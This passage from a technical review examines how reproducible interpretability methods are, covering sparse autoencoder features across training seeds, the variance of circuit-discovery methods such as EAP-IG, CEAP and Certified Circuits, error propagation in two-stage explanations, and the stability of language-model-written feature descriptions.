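A user could ignore the unstable learned features if they had little effect. To test whether this is the case, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable features in one run and four times as many unstable ones in another. They used more unstable features because these are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Although the larger number more than made up for this difference, switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

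However, these measures are averages over ordinary text, so a learned feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect them. Safety auditors may be looking for those situations. According to automated descriptions, the unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns, such as words that start with certain letters.

Even when individual directions don't reappear, the region of activation space they cover may. Suppose a model uses a two-dimensional plane to represent several related properties. One SAE might describe points in the plane using directions that point north and east, and another using northeast and northwest. Both dictionaries cover the same plane, so comparing whole planes would show agreement that comparing single directions could miss.

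Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features. They gave 80 of these features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The learned features corresponding to the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the subspaces they spanned in different SAEs overlapped much more than expected by chance.

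In GPT-2, the directions that best summarise the unstable learned features of one SAE also account for most of the variation among those of another. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions works about equally well on another SAE. This is good evidence that unstable features from different SAEs tend to lie in the same parts of activation space. But the subspace they share is large. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, is about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably, so the overlap alone is little evidence of what the model represents there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

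A researcher can report the shared subspace, but this loses some detail, since a subspace of several hundred dimensions is much harder to interpret than a single direction.

### Pooling learned features across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues also propose a way to build a more reproducible dictionary. They train several SAEs with different seeds and pool the learned features, skipping any feature whose similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the SAEs, use the 16,384 most reproducible features to initialise a new SAE, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

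The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two of four standard benchmark measures and slightly worse on the other two. An SAE built from the least reproducible learned features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

A few source SAEs were enough for stable learned features to dominate the new dictionary. But each source needs a full training run, so the compute required grows with the number of seeds. The final training also made some of the selected learned features less reproducible. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues show, all of these features had a reappearance rate of at least about 0.3 before the final training, but some fell below this afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

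Selecting for reproducibility has the same weakness here as in *RoSHAP*, which ranks input features partly by how stable their scores are. If the model represents something important in a region that every SAE divides differently, none of the directions will score well, and the selection may leave that region poorly covered. The new dictionary is also reproducible partly because its directions were selected for reproducibility. A stricter test would compare two of these SAEs built from separate sets of seeds.

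### How circuit discovery works

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward layers, and whose edges each carry the output of one node to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this graph, and researchers try to find the few that matter for the task.

The method needs pairs of prompts. In the indirect object task, a clean prompt might be "Then, Anna and Paul went to the station. Paul gave a ticket to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Paul" with a third name, so the answer is no longer clear. A single number, such as how much higher the model scores "Anna" than "Paul", summarises the model's behaviour.

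The first step is to measure the causal effect of each edge. The program runs the model on the clean prompt x but replaces the value on edge e with the value that this edge has for the corrupted prompt x′. The effect is the change in the output Y:

$$S(e) = Y\bigl(x,\, a_e(x')\bigr) - Y\bigl(x,\, a_e(x)\bigr)$$

where a_e is the value on the edge. This is exact for a given pair of prompts, but it takes a separate run for each edge. At two runs per edge and prompt, 100 prompts would require about 6.5 million runs of GPT-2 small.

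Most researchers therefore use a gradient approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change:

$$\hat S(e) = \bigl(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\bigr)\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_e}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as activations shift from one prompt's values to the other's. EAP-IG, a refinement based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

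The program then averages each edge's score over all prompt pairs. Finally, it selects the edges with the largest absolute scores and removes any that don't lead to the output. As with a top-k list of input features, a small error in a score near the cutoff can change which edges are selected.

### Instability at each stage

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much variation arises at these stages. They computed exact edge effects only for GPT-2 small, because doing so takes a lot of compute. Across prompts, an edge's exact effect had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 0.5. With EAP scores, the coefficient was often above 1.

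Because the effects are exact, the 0.5 means that an edge matters more for some prompts than for others, not that there is measurement error. The higher figure for EAP includes approximation error that differs between prompts. Part of the increase may instead come from the smaller means of EAP's scores, since dividing by a smaller mean raises the coefficient even if the spread stays the same.

Averaging over prompts reduces both kinds of variation. With 100 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives the average score a standard error of 5%, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10%. Under the swap formula, two edges on either side of the cutoff whose true scores differ by 10% would change places about 8% of the time with a 5% standard error and 24% of the time with a 10% standard error. Averaging doesn't remove errors that EAP makes in the same direction on every prompt.

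To see how this affects the final circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement and "greater than", in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index of their edges.

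The mean overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 with newly drawn datasets, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an overlap of 0.561 and about 89% at 0.80.

The three averages don't cover the same tasks, since Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. Circuits for this task were relatively stable under the bootstrap, and those for GPT-2 small were identical every time. Excluding the task lowers the bootstrap average to about 0.43, which makes its difference from the paraphrasing average even larger.

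Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. This is doubtful, because a bootstrap sample imitates a new dataset of the same size, so the two should give similar overlaps. But for the indirect object task on the base version of Llama, the overlap was 0.39 under the bootstrap and 0.86 with new datasets. The bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Such large differences suggest that the tests also differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

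The Llama circuits also show that overlap is easier to interpret when circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. In a comparison of settings for the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits for the indirect object task had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. It isn't very surprising that circuits too small to reproduce the behaviour also change easily. GPT-2 small gives better evidence of instability, because its bootstrap circuits for the same task disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts but still had a mean overlap of 0.67.

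The researcher's choices can affect the circuit more than the sample does. In the same comparison, two variants of the method produced circuits for the indirect object task with an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. Méloux and colleagues also collected 330 circuits for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small, using many combinations of samples and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits therefore all came from the same small part of the model but often contained different edges.

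They recommend reporting the mean overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples and suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap results, none of the circuits for the indirect object or "greater than" tasks reached 0.8.

### A better estimator and different circuits for different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that these forms of variation have different causes and need different responses. They propose a new estimator, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), for variation due to resampling.

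CEAP changes how the method averages gradients. EAP-IG moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps and gives the gradient g_k at each step the same weight. But the activation a may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP weights each gradient by the change that actually occurs in that step:

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

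Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. If the gradient is 1 during the first step and 5 during the second, the output changes by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG gives 3 because it weights the two gradients equally, as if half of the movement occurred in each step.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scoring rule ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, each with one edge. The branch whose replacement changes the output most always gets the largest absolute score. EAP-IG's rule doesn't guarantee this. Real models also combine branches in other ways, so the theorem covers only part of what they do. It also doesn't address the ranking's variance, so any gain in stability has to be shown by experiment.

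Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness and about the same amount of computation. Because Wu and colleagues tested each sentence template separately and used other models and circuit sizes, it is unclear how much CEAP would improve the overlap of 0.561.

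A better estimator doesn't remove the variation due to rephrasing, because the model itself appears to work differently when a prompt is rephrased. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with many shared edges within each group and almost none across groups. Two circuits from different groups can therefore both be correct, just as explanations of two retrained models can.

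This doesn't contradict the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, since they left out subject–verb agreement. The templates also differ in more than wording. The next verb must agree with the first noun in "The book from the shops" but with the second in "The books that the shop", so a model could plausibly handle these cases differently.

The GPT-2 circuits for subject–verb agreement formed only two clear groups, which a researcher could describe separately. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates, but that doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. The more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet tell in advance which circuit a new template will use, so an intervention that works on known templates may fail on others.

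They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. So the greater overlap may only mean that sparse models reuse the same components more often.

### Why some circuits look extremely unfaithful

The quality of a single circuit can also vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

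$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where Q is the change in the output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0. In one experiment most prompts had low values, but one reached about 20.

Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign because the extreme values mostly come from dividing by a small number. If the full model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.52, the unfaithfulness is 0.04. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.03, the unfaithfulness is 2, although the circuit is off by 0.02 in both cases. In their data, prompts with a small Q in the full model tended to have higher unfaithfulness but smaller absolute errors.

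The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that importance is spread over more edges when the model responds weakly to a prompt. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total. The extreme values exaggerate the problem, but circuits of the same size do cover less of the model's behaviour on such prompts.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

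*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds a stability test into circuit discovery and keeps only the components that pass. The method works with any circuit discovery algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on what remains and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if the runs show with high confidence that the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold τ. If the algorithm leaves it out with probability above τ, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out without a certificate.

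The guarantee covers any r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because the random deletions remove all r edited examples with probability p^r, and in those runs the edit makes no difference. An edit can therefore lower a component's selection probability by at most 1 − p^r. If the selection probability was above τ before the edit, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

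For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 by default, which gives r = 1. After any single edit, a certified component's selection probability is still above 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

The guarantee rules out a change from "in" to "out" but not from "in" to "abstain", so the paper goes too far in claiming that the method's decision about the component can't change. Suppose the algorithm always selects a component unless one particular example is in the dataset, and the component is certified on a dataset without this example. If someone adds the example, the random deletions remove it 60% of the time, so the selection probability drops to 0.6 and the method abstains.

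A radius of 1 is also very small compared with the change made by bootstrapping, which leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average. With τ at 0.95, a radius of 5 would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run. Deleting that many can harm the algorithm when the dataset is small, though Anani and colleagues reach radii of up to 59 with larger datasets. The program can store each example's results and reuse them, so 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one in their tests.

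The method leaves out components that the original algorithm would sometimes select. This did no measurable harm in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit had 13% of the model's edges and the EAP-IG circuit had 30%, and both solved every test prompt. On "greater than", they had 1% and 4% of the edges. Anani and colleagues chose the best certification settings for each language task, which may favour their method somewhat.

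The results for images need more caution. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but each circuit is built for one class, such as crocodiles, and tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would therefore score 100%. The gap between 94% and 7% also means that the certified circuits can't be faithful accounts of what the model does with these images.

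The certificate covers changes to the examples but not to the scoring method, the type of corruption or the model. It also can't detect a misleading pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as water in nearly every crocodile photograph.

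## How error passes from a first explanation to a second

A dictionary of 131,000 learned features is too long for anyone to read, and so is a table of attribution scores for 9,000 borrowers. Analysts therefore often apply a second explanation method to the output of the first, which produces a two-stage explanation. For example, a language model might write a sentence about each learned feature, or a program might sort the borrowers into groups with similar scores.

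Here, A is an explanation that one method computes from the model, and B is an explanation that another method computes from A. B can be wrong about the model because it misdescribes A, or because A is wrong and B describes it accurately. Comparing B with A can reveal only the first kind of error. An applicant who has been refused needs B to be right about the model, which this comparison cannot establish.

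### Added noise and inherited noise

If B is a number, its variance splits in the same way as that of an attribution score under retraining, with A in place of the retrained model:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(B \mid A)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[B \mid A]\bigr)$$

The term E[Var(B|A)] is the noise that the second method adds. It is the variance of B over repeated runs on a fixed A, averaged over the versions of A. The term Var(E[B|A]) is the noise passed on from the first method. It measures how much the average B varies when reruns of the first method change A.

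Suppose a language model reads a table of SHAP scores and rates from 0 to 1 how much a refusal depended on income. When it rates the same table repeatedly, its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.01. When SHAP is rerun to produce new tables, the average rating for each table varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. The total standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.03²), or about 0.032. An analyst who reran only the language model would report 0.01, less than a third of the total.

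Measuring both the inherited noise and the added noise requires a nested experiment, such as 20 SHAP runs with five ratings of each. The variance within each group of five ratings measures the added noise. The variance of the 20 group averages contains the inherited noise plus a fifth of the added noise, so the analyst can subtract that fifth to estimate the inherited noise.

For a list or a sentence, the same identity applies to a yes-or-no property, such as whether B mentions income. If B mentions income in a fraction p of runs, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

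The second method's own noise can only raise the total variance, but the inherited part may be larger or smaller than the variance of A, so the identity doesn't show that B is noisier than A.

### When a second step enlarges noise

The delta method estimates the inherited part when B is a smooth function g of A. Near the true score a, the function is almost a straight line, so a small error in A becomes g′(a) times as large in B:

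$$\mathrm{Var}(B) \approx g'(a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

The noise grows if the slope is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, but the slope depends on the units. Converting scores to percentages multiplies both the scores and the noise by 100, so the noise is no larger relative to the scores. Relative error, also called the coefficient of variation, avoids this problem.

When B depends on several scores, the formula becomes

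$$\mathrm{Var}(B) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the scores, and J holds the slope of B with respect to each score. The result is exact for sums, differences and averages.

Take two scores of 0.10 and 0.05 with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their relative errors are 10% and 20%.

| Second step | Result | Standard deviation | Relative error |
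|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.014 | 28% |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 0.45 | 22% |
| Square of the larger score | 0.010 | 0.002 | 20% |
| Sum | 0.15 | 0.014 | 9% |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.007 | 9% |

The difference between the two scores and their sum have the same standard deviation, but the difference is smaller, so its relative error is larger. A statement such as "income mattered 0.05 more than debt" is therefore less reliable than either score alone, while a statement about their total is more reliable.

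Positively correlated errors can reduce the relative error of the difference between two scores. An unusual background sample, for example, might push both scores in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation r and each score has standard deviation s, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r). With r = 0.9, the relative error of the difference falls to 9%, lower than that of either score. If there are only two input features and their SHAP scores must add up to a fixed total, r is −1 and the relative error rises to 40%.

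In simulations for *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) added small random errors to a network's inputs or last-layer weights, measured how much its attribution scores varied, and compared the results with delta-method estimates. The same calculation applies to two-stage explanations, though they did not study these. The estimates agreed well with the simulations for errors in the weights. For errors in images of handwritten digits, the delta method predicted that the scores would vary less as the errors got smaller, but gradient-based scores varied just as much.

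This mismatch disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The gradient jumps where such a unit switches on, and the delta method can't describe jumps. LIME and Kernel SHAP also kept a minimum level of variation, but this variation came from random sampling, so it belongs to the added noise in the identity above.

For longer chains, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a worst-case bound. If step k adds an error of at most ε_k and multiplies any error it receives by at most L_k, the error e_k after that step satisfies

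$$e_k \le \varepsilon_k + L_k\,e_{k-1}$$

If every step adds an error of 0.01 and can also double the error it receives, the bound on the total error grows from 0.01 to 0.03 to 0.07 over three steps. If each step instead halves the error it receives, the bound grows from 0.01 to 0.015 to 0.0175 and never exceeds 0.02, however long the chain is. The actual error can be smaller than the bound because errors in opposite directions cancel.

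Error often grows because explanations are multiplied together. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a hiring tool that uses the outputs of other companies' models. Its developer receives approximate explanations of those models and combines them with an explanation of the tool, using the chain rule of calculus. If a year of experience raises another company's skill score by 0.5, and each point of skill raises the hiring score by 0.4, a year of experience raises the hiring score by 0.20. If both numbers have independent relative errors of 10%, the product has a relative error of about 14%.

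### Lists, thresholds and clusters

The delta method also fails when the second step makes a hard choice, such as sorting scores into a ranking, because the output jumps. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, treat sorting as a separate step from computing the scores, because stable scores don't guarantee a stable ranking. An arbitrarily small change in the scores can change the order, so no finite L_k covers the sorting step.

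Clustering has the same weakness. If a program sorts applicants by their income scores into groups centred on 0.10 and 0.20, the boundary is at 0.15. An applicant with a true score of 0.151 and noise of 0.01 lands in the wrong group about 46% of the time. The centres also move when the scores change, which can reassign applicants whose own scores stayed the same. In circuit discovery, the all-or-nothing choice is which edges to select. Méloux and colleagues name this selection as one of the points where small fluctuations grow.

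A hard choice, such as whether a score passes a cutoff, can also remove noise. If the cutoff is 0.05 and a score of 0.10 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the score is five standard deviations above the cutoff, so the decision is almost always the same.

*Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) calculates how much averaging helps when a score lies at a cutoff. Suppose a program lists income whenever income's average score exceeds a cutoff, and the true average equals that cutoff. On each new dataset, the program is equally likely to list income or omit it. If a listing counts as 1 and an omission as 0, the variance is 1/4, and larger datasets don't reduce it.

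Bagging repeats the decision on many bootstrap samples and reports the share of yes answers. Across datasets, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. More bootstrap samples can't lower it further because they all come from the same dataset, whose average may itself be too high or too low. Independent reruns can lower the variance further when the noise comes only from the explainer seed, because the share of yes answers over M runs then has a variance of 1/(4M). Three runs match bagging's 1/12, and 25 runs bring the variance down to 0.01.

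Bagging makes no difference to a linear step, since averaging bootstrapped averages returns the original average. Bühlmann and Yu also analysed variable selection, where a program keeps a coefficient only if it passes a significance test. Bagging helped most when the true coefficient was between one and three standard errors from zero, and made results slightly worse when it was exactly zero.

*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves a more general result, that bagging stabilises any base method, whatever the distribution of the data. In Liang and colleagues' summary for methods with bounded outputs, the share of data points whose removal would change the output by at least ε has an upper bound proportional to 1/(nε²), so doubling the number of data points n halves the bound. The guarantee applies to the averaged scores, but sorting them can make the output unstable again.

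One remedy, the inflated top-k, returns more than k items when the cutoff is close. If a rerun moves the scores by a Euclidean distance of less than ε, the two lists are certain to share at least k items. When only two items are candidates for the last place, the method reports both if the gap between their scores is below ε/√2. With ε = 0.02, a third-placed score of 0.10 and a fourth-placed score of 0.09 would both appear, giving a less definite answer of four reasons instead of three.

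When the second step averages scores directly, the gain depends on how far the runs share their errors. The average of m runs has the variance

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr]$$

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two runs. With s = 0.01 and independent errors, ten runs reduce the standard deviation to 0.003. With r = 0.5, as might happen if all the runs share a background sample, they reduce it only to 0.007.

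*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging over 2.71σ²/Δ² retrained models, where Δ is the true gap between two scores and σ is the standard deviation of their difference. Averaging over that many models gives a reversal rate of 5%.

### What B can't recover from A

Averaging can remove noise from A, but not restore what A left out. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If B depends on the model only through A,

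$$I(f; B) \le I(f; A)$$

The second method may use its own random numbers, but it must get all its information about f from the first explanation. The inequality treats f as unknown, as it is to an analyst who can't tell which of several models is in use.

The earlier income-and-debt example shows how much A can omit. The table sets its refusal probabilities beside those of another model.

| Input features known | Original model | Other model |
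|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two models can have the same Shapley values, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt, but use these features differently. In one model, each feature adds more once the other is known, while in the second, income always adds 0.30. An explanation method that receives only the two scores can't distinguish the models.

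B can lose further information because its form limits what it can express. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) applies the inequality to models that predict from human-readable concepts, and adds that no linear model can extract all the information in a concept if the outcome depends on the concept's square. Similarly, if B can only show whether risk rises or falls with age, it will miss a rise at both extremes, even if A records it.

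Under the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information, but it can still make data more useful. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that assigns each case to the nearer of two class averages estimated from training examples. They proved that reducing the number of dimensions before classification, without changing the distance between the true class averages, lowers the classifier's approximate error for any finite, balanced training set.

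Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and ten examples per class, and the true class averages are four noise standard deviations apart. The formula in Turgeman and Tirer then gives an error rate of about 30%, compared with about 10% for 100 dimensions. The best possible classifier, which knows the true averages, has an error rate of 2.3% in both cases.

A person who reads an explanation also falls far short of making the best use of it, so a short summary may help her more than the full table of scores, depending on what the summary drops. The dimension reduction worked because it kept the one direction that separated the classes, which it could learn from extra unlabelled data.

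### How bias carries through

If the first method understates the score for income by 0.03 in every run, the difference between income and debt is 0.03 too low every time. As with a single explanation, more runs don't reveal or remove the bias. Only the second step can cancel it, for example by subtracting a score with the same bias.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a bias in gradient attributions, which estimate how much one part of a network influences another. The softmax function in an attention head turns scores into weights that sum to 1. When one weight is almost 1, the softmax is saturated, and small changes in the scores hardly change the weights. The gradient is then close to zero, so the method underestimates the effect of removing a component that contributes to the highest score.

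Suppose an attention head compares two tokens, and the first scores 10 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. If one component contributes 12 to the first token's score, the gradient estimate of its effect on the weight is about 0.0005. Removing the component would put the first token's score 2 below the second's and reduce its weight to 0.12, a change of 0.88. The gradient calculation involves no random numbers, so every rerun repeats the error. A language model that summarised the strongest influences from these estimates would leave this component out every time.

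A second step can also turn noise into bias. Global SHAP rankings average the absolute values of local scores, and a noisy estimate of zero has a positive absolute value. If a feature has a true score of zero in every row and noise of 0.02, its average absolute score is about 0.016, which ranks it above a feature with an exact score of 0.01 in every row. Averaging over more rows makes this wrong order more consistent, and only more precise local scores can correct it.

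### Accuracy over two steps

Suppose each explanation is either right or wrong, the first method explains the model correctly in 80% of cases, and the second method describes the first explanation correctly in 85%. If the second explanation is right about the model only when both methods succeed, and their successes are independent, it is right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases.

Without independence, B's accuracy P can lie anywhere in the range

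$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

where p and q are the success rates of the two methods. Here the range is 65% to 80%. At the lower end, the methods never fail on the same case, so 20% + 15% = 35% of cases go wrong. At the upper end, the second method fails only where A was already wrong. If the same cases are difficult for both methods, the figure will be above 68%.

If researchers obtained the 85% by testing the second method only on cases where A was right, the answer is exactly 68%, without assuming independence.

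All these figures assume that the second method can't be right when the first is wrong. If the second method corrects a share c of the first method's errors, and still succeeds in 85% of the cases where the first is right, the overall success rate becomes 0.68 + 0.20c. The second method would have to correct 60% of the errors to get back to the first method's 80%.

*Show Me the Answer* (2026) reports cases where a second step corrected an error from the first, though its system locates answers on dashboards and does not explain a model. The first step finds the relevant chart, and the second looks for the answer in that part of the image. The system located the right answer in 14 of the 38 cases where the first step had failed. It was wrong in 150 of the 376 cases where the first step had succeeded, and in 135 of those the second step also failed when given the correct part of the image.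 Overall, the system found the right chart in 91% of cases and the right answer in 58%.

The corrections were possible because a predicted box could contain the answer even if it overlapped too little with the chart to count as correct. The answer-finding step also received part of the original image, not just a description of it.

### When explaining an explanation adds error

Explaining an explanation can reduce error instead of compounding it. For example, a second step that averages ten independent SHAP runs for one applicant gives a better estimate than a single run, as long as it adds little noise of its own.

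Outside knowledge can also improve the result, because the data-processing inequality no longer applies if the second method has another source of information about the model. A language model may have learned how credit models usually work and so reject an implausible score. This helps with typical models but can hide unusual ones. If payment history is the main factor in 90% of credit models, a second method that always names payment history is right 90% of the time without reading the first explanation, but it is wrong about the other 10%, which are the models an auditor would most want to find.

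It is safer for the second method to return to the model. It could change the input features that A lists and check whether the output responds as predicted. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, and the check rejects 90% of wrong explanations and 5% of right ones. It accepts a right explanation in 76% of cases and a wrong one in 2%, so about 97% of accepted explanations are right. The remaining 22% of cases have no accepted explanation, and rerunning the first method won't help if its error is systematic. The check must also not share the first method's bias. For the saturated attention head, a gradient estimate would confirm the error, while removing the component would expose it.

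For explanations that are right or wrong, a loss of accuracy is certain if B can be right only when A is, and the second method sometimes fails on a correct A. For a numerical score, B is noisier than a single first-stage run if the noise left after averaging, plus the second method's own variance τ², exceeds the original variance:

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr] + \tau^2 > s^2$$

With ten independent runs and s = 0.01, the second method can add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.0095 before B becomes worse than one run. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.0067. With a single run (m = 1), any added noise makes the result worse.

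## Experiments in which language models describe learned features

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns have no labels, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one in a sentence. The result is a two-stage explanation, because the language model works from the SAE's output rather than from the network being studied.

### From a learned feature to a scored description

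van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how repeatable these descriptions and their scores are. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network and its SAE on a sample of text, and record how strongly each learned feature activates.
2. Select ten passages that strongly activate a given learned feature.
3. Ask a describing model what the passages have in common, in one or two sentences.
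4. Give the description to a scoring model, and ask it to predict how the learned feature responds to a set of passages.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Researchers calculate the final score in several ways, and van der Ben and colleagues used four of them.

| Score | What the scoring model does | How the answers become a score | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
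| Simulation | Predicts the strength of activation from 0 to 10 | Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0 |
| Detection | Sorts passages into activating and non-activating | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | Average precision | About the share of passages that express the concept |

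AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If the scoring model outputs only yes or no, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. If the model correctly classifies seven of ten activating passages and six of ten others, the detection score is 0.65.

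Purity measures whether the passages with the strongest activations express the concept. Suppose four passages are ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and the scoring model finds the concept in the first and third. Precision at each rank is the share of passages up to that point that express the concept, which is 1/1 at the first passage and 2/3 at the third. The average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

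All four scores compare the description with the learned feature, so they can't measure whether the feature itself captures anything true about the network.

### Rerunning the procedure

van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual language model. For each experiment, they aimed for about 250 randomly chosen learned features that were active in the text sample. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions by default, and it did all the scoring. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

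- They took the text from four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- They made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated each learned feature most.
- They replaced Gemini Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the describing model.
- They had Gemini Flash reword each description three times without changing its meaning.

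For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between learned features. They regard an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one of at least 0.75 as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
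| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording the descriptions hardly affected their simulation and detection scores. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from two wordings shared about seven learned features for simulation and nine for detection. Gemini Flash both reworded and scored the descriptions, which could have made the scores look more robust than they are. But when GPT-4o-mini did the rewording, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

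Drawing new passages changed the top-ten lists much more. For simulation, the lists from two draws shared fewer than one learned feature on average, about as many as two random lists would share. For detection and purity, the overlap was one to about two times the chance level. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three shared learned features out of ten, although van der Ben and colleagues consider it the least reliable score overall. Average fuzzing scores were only slightly above the chance level of 0.5, so they did little to separate good descriptions from bad ones.

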